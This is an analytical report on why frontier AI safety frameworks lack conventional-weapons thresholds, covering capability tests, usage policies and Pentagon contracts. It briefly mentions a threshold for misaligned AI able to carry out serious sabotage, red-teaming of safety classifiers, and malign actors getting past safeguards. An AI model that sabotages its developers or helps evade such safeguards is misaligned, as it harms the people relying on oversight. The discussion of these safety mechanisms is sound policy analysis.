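# Whether commercial incentives explain the missing conventional-weapons thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

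## How safety frameworks work and what a conventional-weapons threshold would be

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it looks for in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework later that year. Sixteen companies promised to write such documents at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had published one by the time of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organization that helped to invent the idea. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but a California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

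The twelve frameworks cover many of the same threats, most often biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. None of them lists conventional weapons. These are weapons other than chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, such as firearms, missiles, armed drones and bombs, together with the systems that aim and control them. Several of the companies behind the frameworks sell to armed forces or hope to, and some critics think this commercial interest is connected to the omission.

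There are four proposed explanations for why developers set no threshold for conventional weapons, and more than one can be true. The commercial explanation is that a threshold would hurt developers' current or hoped-for business with militaries, intelligence agencies and their suppliers. The state-authority explanation is that governments should control lawful weapons, so a company has no standing to set a threshold. The catastrophe-focus explanation is that frameworks cover only the largest and least reversible harms, and conventional weapons mostly fall short of that. The measurement explanation is that help with such weapons is too hard to define and test.

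### The if-then rule

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the working part of a framework an "if-then commitment". The developer describes a dangerous level of ability in advance (the capability threshold), tests each new model for it, and applies stronger safeguards if the model has it. The *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, adds a final decision about whether the model, with its safeguards on, is safe enough to release or train further. The arrangement is appealing because a company can prepare for a danger that does not exist yet without adding safeguards too early.

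OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still described as the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), for example, bases its biological threshold on a threat model, a plausible route from the model to the harm. The threat model is terrorism by non-state actors using known biological or chemical agents. A model therefore reaches the threshold called High if it gives novices enough "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is measured against what a person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches a higher threshold, Critical, if it can help experts create highly dangerous new agents, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention.

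Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance to signal that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence and can ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies. If the group concludes that the model has crossed the capability threshold, it judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

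OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports four tests for the High threshold:

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Score | Score counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge of the biothreat process | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
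| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column adjusts for refusals, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. With that adjustment, three of the four scores are above the line; without it, only two are. OpenAI added that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and decided to treat the model as High as a precaution. It had made a similar choice a year earlier. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards anyway. The most developed threshold in the field is therefore a judgment call based on proxy tests, which weakens the objection that a conventional-weapons threshold would be imprecise.

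A High finding leads to protections against theft and misuse of the model. Against misuse, OpenAI lists refusals that hold up against attempts to trick the model, monitoring that catches bad actors in time, and "trust-based access", which limits the model to people who will not use it for the harm in question. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Its protections include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers and block forbidden ones), with exemptions for trusted users.

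Companies differ in how firmly they commit to the "then", and Anthropic's commitment has loosened. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its policy, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It plans to keep up the biological protections regardless of what competitors do.

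### Uplift, dual use and the letter E

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Some people write CBRNE, adding an E for high-yield explosives, which is the closest the usual vocabulary comes to conventional weapons. Bengio and colleagues' glossary has entries for CBRN, biological weapons and chemical weapons, but none for CBRNE or conventional weapons.

Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with a model than with the other tools they have. An uplift study measures it by comparing a group that has the model with a group that has only, for example, the internet. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), most frameworks require such a study to use non-experts, to concern the reliable production and deployment of a weapon, and to find "material" uplift, which the paper interprets as statistically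 significant and of meaningful size. Developers are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 25% for the precision of its thresholds because it relies on "material uplift" without defining how much is material.

Dual use means that the same knowledge serves good and harmful ends. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of biological research skills that speed up drug discovery but could also lower the barriers to making a biological weapon. The overlap is, if anything, wider for conventional weapons. Software that keeps a drone steady in wind works equally well over a farm and over a battlefield, and much ordinary aerospace, chemical and mechanical engineering also has both civilian and military uses.

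### Thresholds, usage policies and contracts

Arguments about AI and weapons often run together three different instruments.

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, regardless of who uses it, and developers test the model against it. A usage policy concerns what customers may do, and developers enforce it. OpenAI, for example, describes rules that apply to all users of its services, with automated and human review to find violations. A contract term concerns what one customer may do, and may be stricter or looser than the general policy, depending on what the two sides negotiated.

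A company's safety framework, usage policy and military contracts can each treat the same capability differently. A company may forbid all its customers to design weapons without ever testing how well its model can design them. It may also test for a dangerous ability, find it, block it for the public, and sell it to a defense ministry under contract. So a ban on weapons development in a usage policy does not substitute for the thresholds missing from the frameworks, and a generous military contract does not by itself show that anyone omitted them on purpose. Anthropic says explicitly that its framework covers catastrophic risks and that its Usage Policy and research on societal impacts address other concerns. But the framework also assigns a designated officer to review major contracts for consistency with it, so anything in the framework can become a reason to question a deal.

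### Whose use a threshold would concern

"Help with conventional weapons" covers very different people, and the four explanations do not do equally well for all of them.

OpenAI wrote its High biological threshold with non-state actors in mind. The conventional-weapons equivalent would be a militia or a lone attacker who wants a guided weapon but does not know how to build one. The commercial explanation looks weak for criminals and armed groups because they are not the customers a defense business depends on, and no army would object to a chatbot refusing to teach them missile guidance. A milder version could still hold if developers fear that filters would irritate ordinary engineering firms. The state-authority explanation is not much stronger, since governments mostly want this kind of help stopped. The catastrophe-focus explanation is more plausible because an improvised weapon can kill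 many people, but rarely thousands.

Hostile states already employ weapons engineers, so a tester would have to show that a model adds something to a skilled team. This favors the measurement explanation. The catastrophe-focus explanation is weaker for these states, because a war fought with missiles and drones can easily kill thousands. Developers have not always excluded state programs from their frameworks. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, had a CBRN threshold for substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs".

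The developer's own military customers want the capability and have a lawful claim to it. The commercial and state-authority explanations are both strongest for this group, and they are hard to tell apart because a company would leave out the same threshold whether it respected the government's authority over weapons or wanted the government's money.

### An illustrative threshold

The following threshold is an invented example, modeled on the biological thresholds. No developer has adopted it.

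> This threshold is only an illustration. A model crosses it if the model can help people with a basic technical background and no weapons training build and use a conventional weapon able to kill hundreds of people in one attack, such as a guided missile or a group of armed drones that find targets without an operator, and those people could not have done so with the tools available in 2021. The developer will not release such a model without first adding safeguards that block this help, vetting anyone it exempts from them, and protecting the model against theft.

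The wording of this threshold determines what it covers. "Hundreds" is well below OpenAI's bar for severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few conventional weapons in the hands of novices would meet that bar. "No weapons training" leaves out states, so a version for hostile states would need to specify a skilled team and how much the model speeds up its work.

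A developer that adopted this text would have to write down how the harm could occur, build tests, and set in advance the scores that count as warnings. The tests would probably use safe stand-ins, much as biological tests use questions about faulty lab protocols rather than about making a weapon. The developer would then have to run the tests on every new frontier model and hold back any model that crossed the threshold until the safeguards worked. If it followed OpenAI's practice, it would also publish a summary of the results.

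Under the illustrative threshold, a developer would not have to make its model worse at engineering or withhold it permanently. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, its highest level, in cybersecurity, and released it with stronger protections. The developer could also keep selling to armed forces, because a vetted military customer could receive an exemption, much as trusted users of Claude can already receive one from Anthropic's classifiers. The illustration does not address whether an army may let a model pick targets, which is a matter for law and the contract.

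A threshold against amateurs, with exemptions for vetted customers, would cost a developer's defense business little in direct sales, so a developer worried about revenue would need some further reason to avoid it. It might not want test results on record showing that its product can help build weapons, or it might not want to give safety staff formal grounds to object to a contract. A threshold meant to restrain military customers would have to drop the exemption, which would clearly conflict with revenue. Critics who say that developers avoid a threshold to protect their contracts should therefore specify which kind of threshold they mean.

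### Why the threshold was missing at first and why it is missing now

The reasons developers left conventional weapons out of the first frameworks in 2023 may differ from the reasons these weapons are still absent.

Frameworks change often. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it made AI self-improvement a tracked category, moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to a list of subjects for further research, and removed persuasion. Each revision was a chance to add conventional weapons. A company may have left them out at first because its staff were thinking about pandemics, and later because by then it had a contract to protect. It may also have had no new reason for leaving them out, since omissions tend to persist when nobody complains about them.

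Why developers originally left out a conventional-weapons threshold and why they haven't added one since are separate questions that need different evidence. The evidence for the first is what developers wrote in 2023 and what business they had or wanted then. A contract that a company signed in 2025 cannot explain an omission from 2023 unless the company already had such work in view, but it could explain why the company didn't add a threshold later. To test that explanation, it would be useful to know whether anyone inside or outside the company proposed a threshold, and how the company responded.

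## What the published frameworks cover and where conventional weapons appear

Developers' frameworks list similar severe risks. The table gives the risk areas for the twelve companies that METR compared. Anthropic's entry comes from its current edition. The others come from 2024 or 2025 editions and may be out of date, because companies revise these documents often.

| Developer | Edition | Risk areas |
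|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | CBRN, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI research, misaligned AI |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | CBRN, cyberattack, advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | February 2025 | CBRN, cyberattack, automated AI research |
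| Meta | February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack |
| xAI | August 2025 | CBRN, cyberattack, loss of control |
| Nvidia | 2025 | CBRN, cyberattack, manipulation, discrimination at scale |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | February 2025 | Biological weapons, cyberattack |
| Cohere (Canada) | February 2025 | Malicious uses such as malware, harmful outputs in business use |
| Naver (South Korea) | 2024 | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons |
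| Magic | 2024 | Biological weapons, cyberattack, AI research, autonomous replication |

Every weapons entry in the frameworks, from American and non-American companies alike, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or some subset of them. Some companies have gone beyond the common core of biology, cyberattack and AI research. Google DeepMind added manipulation and Nvidia added discrimination, but no company added conventional weapons such as missiles, drones or bombs.

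The Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and G42 frameworks also have no nuclear threshold in these editions, although people often describe the frameworks as covering "CBRN". An explanation for the missing conventional-weapons threshold should therefore be checked against the nuclear case.

The omissions matter outside the companies because lawmakers have built on these frameworks. GovAI lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the regulations that used them as a foundation.

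### Reasons for leaving a risk out

A company may have a good reason for leaving out a risk, but outsiders can judge that reason only if the company gives it. The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, including whether a company justifies its exclusions. The frameworks' overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

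Anthropic's older *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) gives an idea of what a justified exclusion looks like. It set no threshold for cyberattack or persuasion. Anthropic put cyberattack on a watch list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but whose thresholds it could not yet specify. It promised specialized tests, consultation with experts and updates roughly every six months. It left persuasion out altogether, explaining in a footnote that it recognized the risk but did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it.

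Anthropic did not put conventional weapons on its watch list or explain why it left them out. Cyberattack was the only item on the list, and persuasion was the only exclusion explained alongside it. This counts against the measurement explanation, at least in Anthropic's case. The watch list was for capabilities that the company could not yet define, so if conventional weapons were left out of the thresholds because they were hard to define, the list was the natural place for them.

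According to the same policy, Anthropic chose its priorities using commissioned research, subject experts, forecasters, public research and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Companies that talk to each other and consult similar experts will tend to produce similar lists with similar omissions. That all twelve companies left out conventional weapons is therefore weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks, because they probably did not decide independently.

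### "Weapons development" in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic is a partial exception. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: one covers helping people with basic technical training, and the other covers helping capable teams develop novel weapons. A third concerns misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, when they have enough access to carry out serious sabotage.

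The fourth, "Automated R&D in key domains", covers AI systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples.

"Weapons development" has no qualifier here, so on a plain reading it includes missiles and armed drones. This is the only place where the policy covers them. The words "military" and "explosives" do not appear in the document, and "conventional" appears only inside "unconventional", in a passage about security research. The only other weapons mentioned in the current thresholds are chemical or biological.

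Anthropic then narrows the fourth threshold, saying that for now its "evaluations will focus specifically on AI R&D". It gives three reasons: AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems, it is easier to assess than the other fields, and speeding it up could by itself improve AI so quickly that all the other threats arrive soon afterward.

Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

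- Its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is automating AI research.

The second case applies when Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Doubling means two years of progress in one year, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

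Neither case involves measuring weapons work. Suppose a model could design a better guided missile than any human team but made AI research only 50% faster. It would not meet the threshold, even though weapons development is one of Anthropic's four example fields.

Anthropic's third reason treats AI research ability as a warning of capabilities in other fields. The idea goes back at least to October 2024, when the company added its first AI research threshold and wrote that reaching it might be an early sign of the ability to automate research in other domains. The idea has some merit, since a system that can do the work of a whole AI laboratory can probably do a lot of aerospace engineering too. But the warning could come too late, because a model could easily gain the skills needed to help someone build a guided drone well before it can replace Anthropic's research staff.

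The fourth threshold also addresses a different danger from the illustrative threshold above, which concerned amateurs. Anthropic is worried about large research teams and the balance of power between states, so a model that taught a militia to build a guided weapon would fall far short of this threshold.

Coverage of hostile states is better, at least on paper. Anthropic recommends that any developer past this threshold make a strong argument that no group of users, "including those backed by top-tier states", has become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This could cover a foreign missile program if the harm were large enough. But it is an industry-wide recommendation that Anthropic cannot commit to following on its own. Anthropic's bar for catastrophe is also high, and its examples are existential threats and the destabilization of global systems.

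### A threshold met without a weapons test

Anthropic has now declared this threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced the decision on November 10 in an amendment to the prospectus for its public share offering. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed from current ones. One day earlier, in the safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, although it was uncertain.

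The public argument about the decision concerns only AI research, one of the four example fields. METR, which reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, calculated that the company's figures implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. The policy does not require Anthropic to produce any figure for weapons development.

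The response to crossing the threshold is equally general. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and analyze the logs for threats, assess its models' alignment systematically, get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, and publish reports on the results with outside review. Better security could prevent a model from being stolen and used in a foreign weapons program. But none of these plans includes testing how well a model designs conventional weapons, or requires Anthropic to block customers who ask for help designing them.

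Anthropic has had chances to fill this gap. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), released in February, already included "weapons development" among its examples and limited evaluation to AI research "for now". The test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers found this ambiguous, and version 3.1 clarified that the doubling refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 changed the test again to exclude constant or slowing progress, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools.

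Anthropic revised the AI part of this threshold twice in five months and left the weapons part unchanged. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two recently updated thresholds, one for AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. There seems to be no later edition of the policy, since the August report was still the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page when Zinner checked in mid-November.

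The revisions do not reveal a motive. The AI part needed urgent attention because Anthropic's models were approaching it, and a company with limited time would fix the part it was about to use. Still, Anthropic has not given an end date for "for now" or specified what would make it start evaluating weapons development.

### The threshold for state weapons programs

Anthropic also once had a threshold that dealt directly with governments' weapons. In March 2025, it added a level called CBRN-4 to its policy, which a model would reach if it could "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" that already had expert teams. Anthropic said a model could do this by designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing work, or dramatically lowering the technical barriers.

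Anthropic expected a model at the CBRN-4 level to need ASL-4 safeguards. ASL, or AI Safety Level, is Anthropic's name for its numbered sets of protections, and ASL-4 was two levels above the ASL-2 protections then in force for all its models. Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve and promised details in a later update. It therefore added the CBRN-4 threshold before it had a complete plan for responding to a model that reached it.

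The wording changed as Anthropic rewrote the policy:

| Version | Who the model would help | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts | Chemical and biological, with potential damage far beyond COVID-19 |
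| 3.4 (July 2026) | A well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist | Novel chemical and biological, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The current threshold no longer explicitly mentions state programs, or radiological and nuclear weapons. It may still cover states, because Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international universities, which could be a small government program or a rich private group. Anthropic says it aims to focus on teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors.

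CBRN-4 shows that a developer can write a threshold for help to a government. Anthropic would have had no reason to write it if it had believed that state weapons programs were none of a company's business. The comparison is limited, though, because international treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, while most conventional weapons are lawful. Also, "moderately resourced" hardly describes the United States, so a threshold of this kind would not obviously restrict sales to Anthropic's largest potential military customer.

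The current wording also addresses a problem that a conventional-weapons threshold for hostile states would face, which is that those states already have engineers. Anthropic asks whether the model can replace a scarce expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom the team would have needed if the best AI models available were those of 2023. A developer could write the same criterion for missile-guidance specialists, but it is less clear whether anyone could test it.

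### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI has no equivalent of the "weapons development" example. It uses five published criteria to select the three risk areas in its Preparedness Framework. It also has a separate list of research subjects, which includes nuclear and radiological weapons. That list serves roughly the same purpose as Anthropic's watch list did in 2025, and it doesn't include conventional weapons either.

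### Where conventional weapons do appear

Both companies have explicit rules about conventional weapons in their usage policies.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, bans use of the company's services for "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE", where the E stands for explosives. OpenAI has therefore considered conventional weapons as a category, so a failure to think of them does not explain why they are missing from its Preparedness Framework.

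The ban may not apply to every customer, because OpenAI can grant specific partners case-by-case exceptions to some of its restrictions, for example for national security, intelligence and law enforcement. It considers the partner's identity, intended use, safeguards and commitments. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Customers must also follow OpenAI's requirements on human judgment in high-stakes decisions, including the use of force. OpenAI does not specify which restrictions it may lift, so it is unclear from the policy whether an approved military customer could use its models to design a weapon.

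The equivalent part of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is longer and more technical. Under the heading "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons", Anthropic forbids customers to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons, explosives, dangerous materials" and other systems designed to deliver lethal or destructive force. Customers also may not write software for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", or "weaponize or integrate weapons onto drones, vehicles, or any unmanned or autonomous platforms". A separate surveillance rule forbids tracking people without their consent, and one of the examples listed is battlefield management.

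Anthropic does not ban whole industries, so an arms manufacturer could presumably use Claude for its payroll. Anthropic can also write contracts with certain government customers that tailor the restrictions to their public mission and legal authorities, if it judges the contract's limits and the safeguards adequate.

The rule was less detailed in spring 2026. A copy from then in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) has shorter items on turning materials into weapons, delivering them, and evading controls on buying them, plus a ban on making high-yield explosives or CBRN weapons. It has no separate items on fire control or drones. In 2026, therefore, someone at Anthropic spent time working out what conventional-weapons misuse looks like, and the company issued five editions of its safety framework the same year. This makes it hard to explain the missing threshold as a simple oversight,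 although different staff may write the two documents, and a usage rule is much easier to write than a threshold because it needs no test.

Anthropic also looks for violations. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers conventional weapons development as well as biological risks, according to The News International's *Anthropic tightens AI rules to prevent biological weapons development* (2026). In *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, Trevithick (2026) describes the report as a stark picture of malign actors using commercial American AI services despite the safeguards.

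This makes the gap in the framework harder to dismiss as theoretical, since people are evidently trying to get this kind of help. It does not establish uplift, because a missile engineer who uses Claude may be getting something that was otherwise out of reach or may just be saving an afternoon of looking things up. Capability evaluations are meant to distinguish these cases, which account monitoring cannot do alone.

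Under its usage policy, Anthropic can warn customers, slow down their access, suspend them or cut them off. These steps mostly come after somebody has started misusing a model. Real-time filters can act sooner, and Anthropic has them in "select domains". The two programs it mentions for customers who need adjusted filters are for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Filters in the framework get more support. Anthropic has committed to keeping its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first ones, and to having people attack them continually. The company also set a public safety goal of building an internal method for breaking these classifiers that would match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed this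 goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated attack system with bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers from April to September.

The framework does not require Anthropic to do this for conventional weapons. The company can run classifiers against missile or drone requests under its usage policy, but it could weaken or remove those classifiers without changing the framework, and its risk reports would not have to assess how well they work.

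### What is missing

In the framework editions considered here, none of the companies in METR's comparison has a capability threshold for helping people design, build or use conventional weapons. Anthropic comes closest, with a threshold that in principle includes automated weapons development, but it has no criteria for recognizing that ability, and its policy currently limits the evaluations to AI research. The gap is in what companies have committed to do before releasing a model. They may still test or filter for conventional weapons voluntarily, and at least two forbid most customers to use their models for such weapons.

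## The case that defense business explains the gap

Armed forces want AI that can pick out targets, steer drones and speed up weapons design, and the leading American developers want to sell to them. According to the commercial explanation, this is why frameworks have thresholds for nerve agents and engineered viruses, which hardly any lawful customer wants, but none for missiles and drones, which governments buy every year. A developer loses very little business by treating help with a bioweapon as a danger sign, but it might lose a lot by treating help with missile guidance the same way.

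Much of the published argument that defense business explains the gap comes from people who work at or with the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry and has criticized the AI safety debate for leaving out war. Only part of their case concerns commercial motives.

### The critics' argument

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) starts from what militaries already do with AI. The best-established use is intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), which amounts to finding people and objects and helping to decide which to attack. The paper's main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza and that, by the paper's account, contributed to a large civilian death toll. These systems are not general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude,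 but vendors now offer such models for similar jobs. The defense contractor Primer, for example, advertised a product that automatically writes targeting reports from public sources.

Policymakers, meanwhile, were mostly discussing whether a chatbot could help someone make a CBRN weapon, a risk that Khlaaf and colleagues consider hypothetical. They argue that this focus distorted the rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Almost no existing model had passed that threshold, so the requirement did not cover the models that militaries were already using. The order also did not address the personal data in commercial models' training sets, which Khlaaf and colleagues see as a bigger danger. Data that companies collect to target advertisements can also help an army find a person, and outsiders can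 extract some of it by querying a model.

Almost all of this is about effects rather than motive. Khlaaf and colleagues leave open whether ISTAR was neglected to weaken regulation or simply through lack of thought. Either way, their recommendations would hurt business. They suggest that militaries may need AI systems entirely separate from commercial models, and a developer that agreed could no longer sell its ordinary model to the Pentagon.

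Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, criticize the safety frameworks directly. They explain that in established safety engineering, a threshold marks how much risk a society will accept from a particular system in a particular use. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people. Engineers then have to show that a system stays under its limit. On one common scale, the strictest grade allows a safety system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

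AI developers' thresholds describe what a model can do in general, and Khlaaf and Myers West complain that words such as "catastrophe" come without numbers. OpenAI's framework does define severe harm as thousands of deaths, but it sets no probability at which the risk of such an event becomes unacceptable. In their view, companies that call this "safety" get credit for meeting a standard they have replaced, and the military ends up with systems that ordinary defense testing would reject.

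Khlaaf and Myers West make a stronger allegation of motive. They write that people with a "self-interest" in deploying AI now decide how much risk is acceptable, and that these people use talk of an arms race with China to speed up military adoption. But they say safety standards are being weakened "purposely or inadvertently", so they don't claim the weakening is deliberate.

Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, was blunter in a later interview for The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. She said that developers' risk forecasts tend to stress "self-beneficial" risks, such as an arms race or speculative threats to human existence, and that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. They do choose which dangerous capabilities to test for while selling to customers who want some of those capabilities.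 It's harder to show that this conflict changed what went into the frameworks.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) describe how commercial interests can shape security rules without a conspiracy. When compliance depends on assets that a few firms control, those firms gain influence over which risks count. Their case study is American export policy. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that limited exports of AI chips and models based on computing power. Within four months it announced that it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on industry and diplomatic relations. In December the government allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved customers in China under a revenue-sharing arrangement. According to Gupta and Reddie, nobody had properly defined the "weaponization" that the rule was meant to prevent, so the government could relax the rule without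 showing that the danger had passed.

That is a good example of commercial pressure on a security rule, although the rule was a government's and the pressure was public. Commercial interests can influence a safety framework more easily, because the company with those interests also writes the framework. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, similarly argues that in military procurement, industry leaders increasingly shape the testing and oversight of products in which they have a financial stake.

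Khlaaf and Myers West would probably not welcome a conventional-weapons threshold. A threshold like the illustrative one above would test whether a model helps amateurs build a weapon, but they are more worried about whether an AI system hits the right target. They regard general capability tests as a weak substitute for testing a specific system in its intended use. They compare testing specific systems to aviation certification, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not aircraft in general. Their work supports the claim that self-interested companies decide which risks matter, but it is not evidence that companies deliberately left out conventional weapons.

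Other critics address the gap more directly. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that OpenAI's framework does not call for evaluating, or even researching, lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives. The Current Affairs opinion piece *"AI Ethics" Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use* criticizes discussions of AI ethics for leaving out the use of AI to build weapons.

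### What the Pentagon bought in 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support. The Pentagon was no clearer about testing. When the trade publication DefenseScoop asked it about the contracts, an official referred to "risk management practices". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, called the reply a missed opportunity to promise that the Pentagon would work closely with the companies on testing their models.

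The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, though the government blacked out much of the text. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The possible uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four contracts list autonomous systems among the areas where the Pentagon hoped to see the models refined. The prototypes later became the basis for AI tools on the military's classified networks.

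All four contracts also contain an information-sharing provision. The companies advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform and what may come next. In return, they can receive test data for military tasks, as well as briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies".

This last phrase matters because safety frameworks also govern the release of models. The Pentagon has a formal way to tell developers what it needs before they release a model, although nothing in the published extracts gives it a veto. A developer that receives the test data, which includes benchmarks for military tasks, also has some of what it would need to measure military capabilities for safety purposes, unless the benchmarks cover only tasks such as logistics and paperwork.

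The companies also agreed to hold "risk forecasting" exercises, in which they predict dangers from upcoming models so that the Pentagon can avoid surprises. So they were considering military risks on behalf of a paying customer while their public frameworks had no threshold for conventional weapons. Khlaaf doubts that these forecasts are very useful, given that the companies make them themselves.

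### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One clause in the papers is disputed. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), published on September 8, a version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003 listed testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defined these as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version P00003.

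OpenAI's spokesman said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it.

The government's account changed several times:

- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract.
- Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
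- A Pentagon official suggested that the document might be a draft, but said he was unsure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it.
- Days later, the lawyer stated that it was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date.
- The Pentagon then said that the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received is labeled a draft. It discloses that it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, so it is not a neutral party. An update to the contract from February 27, which opened the military's classified networks to OpenAI, still has the heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything below it.

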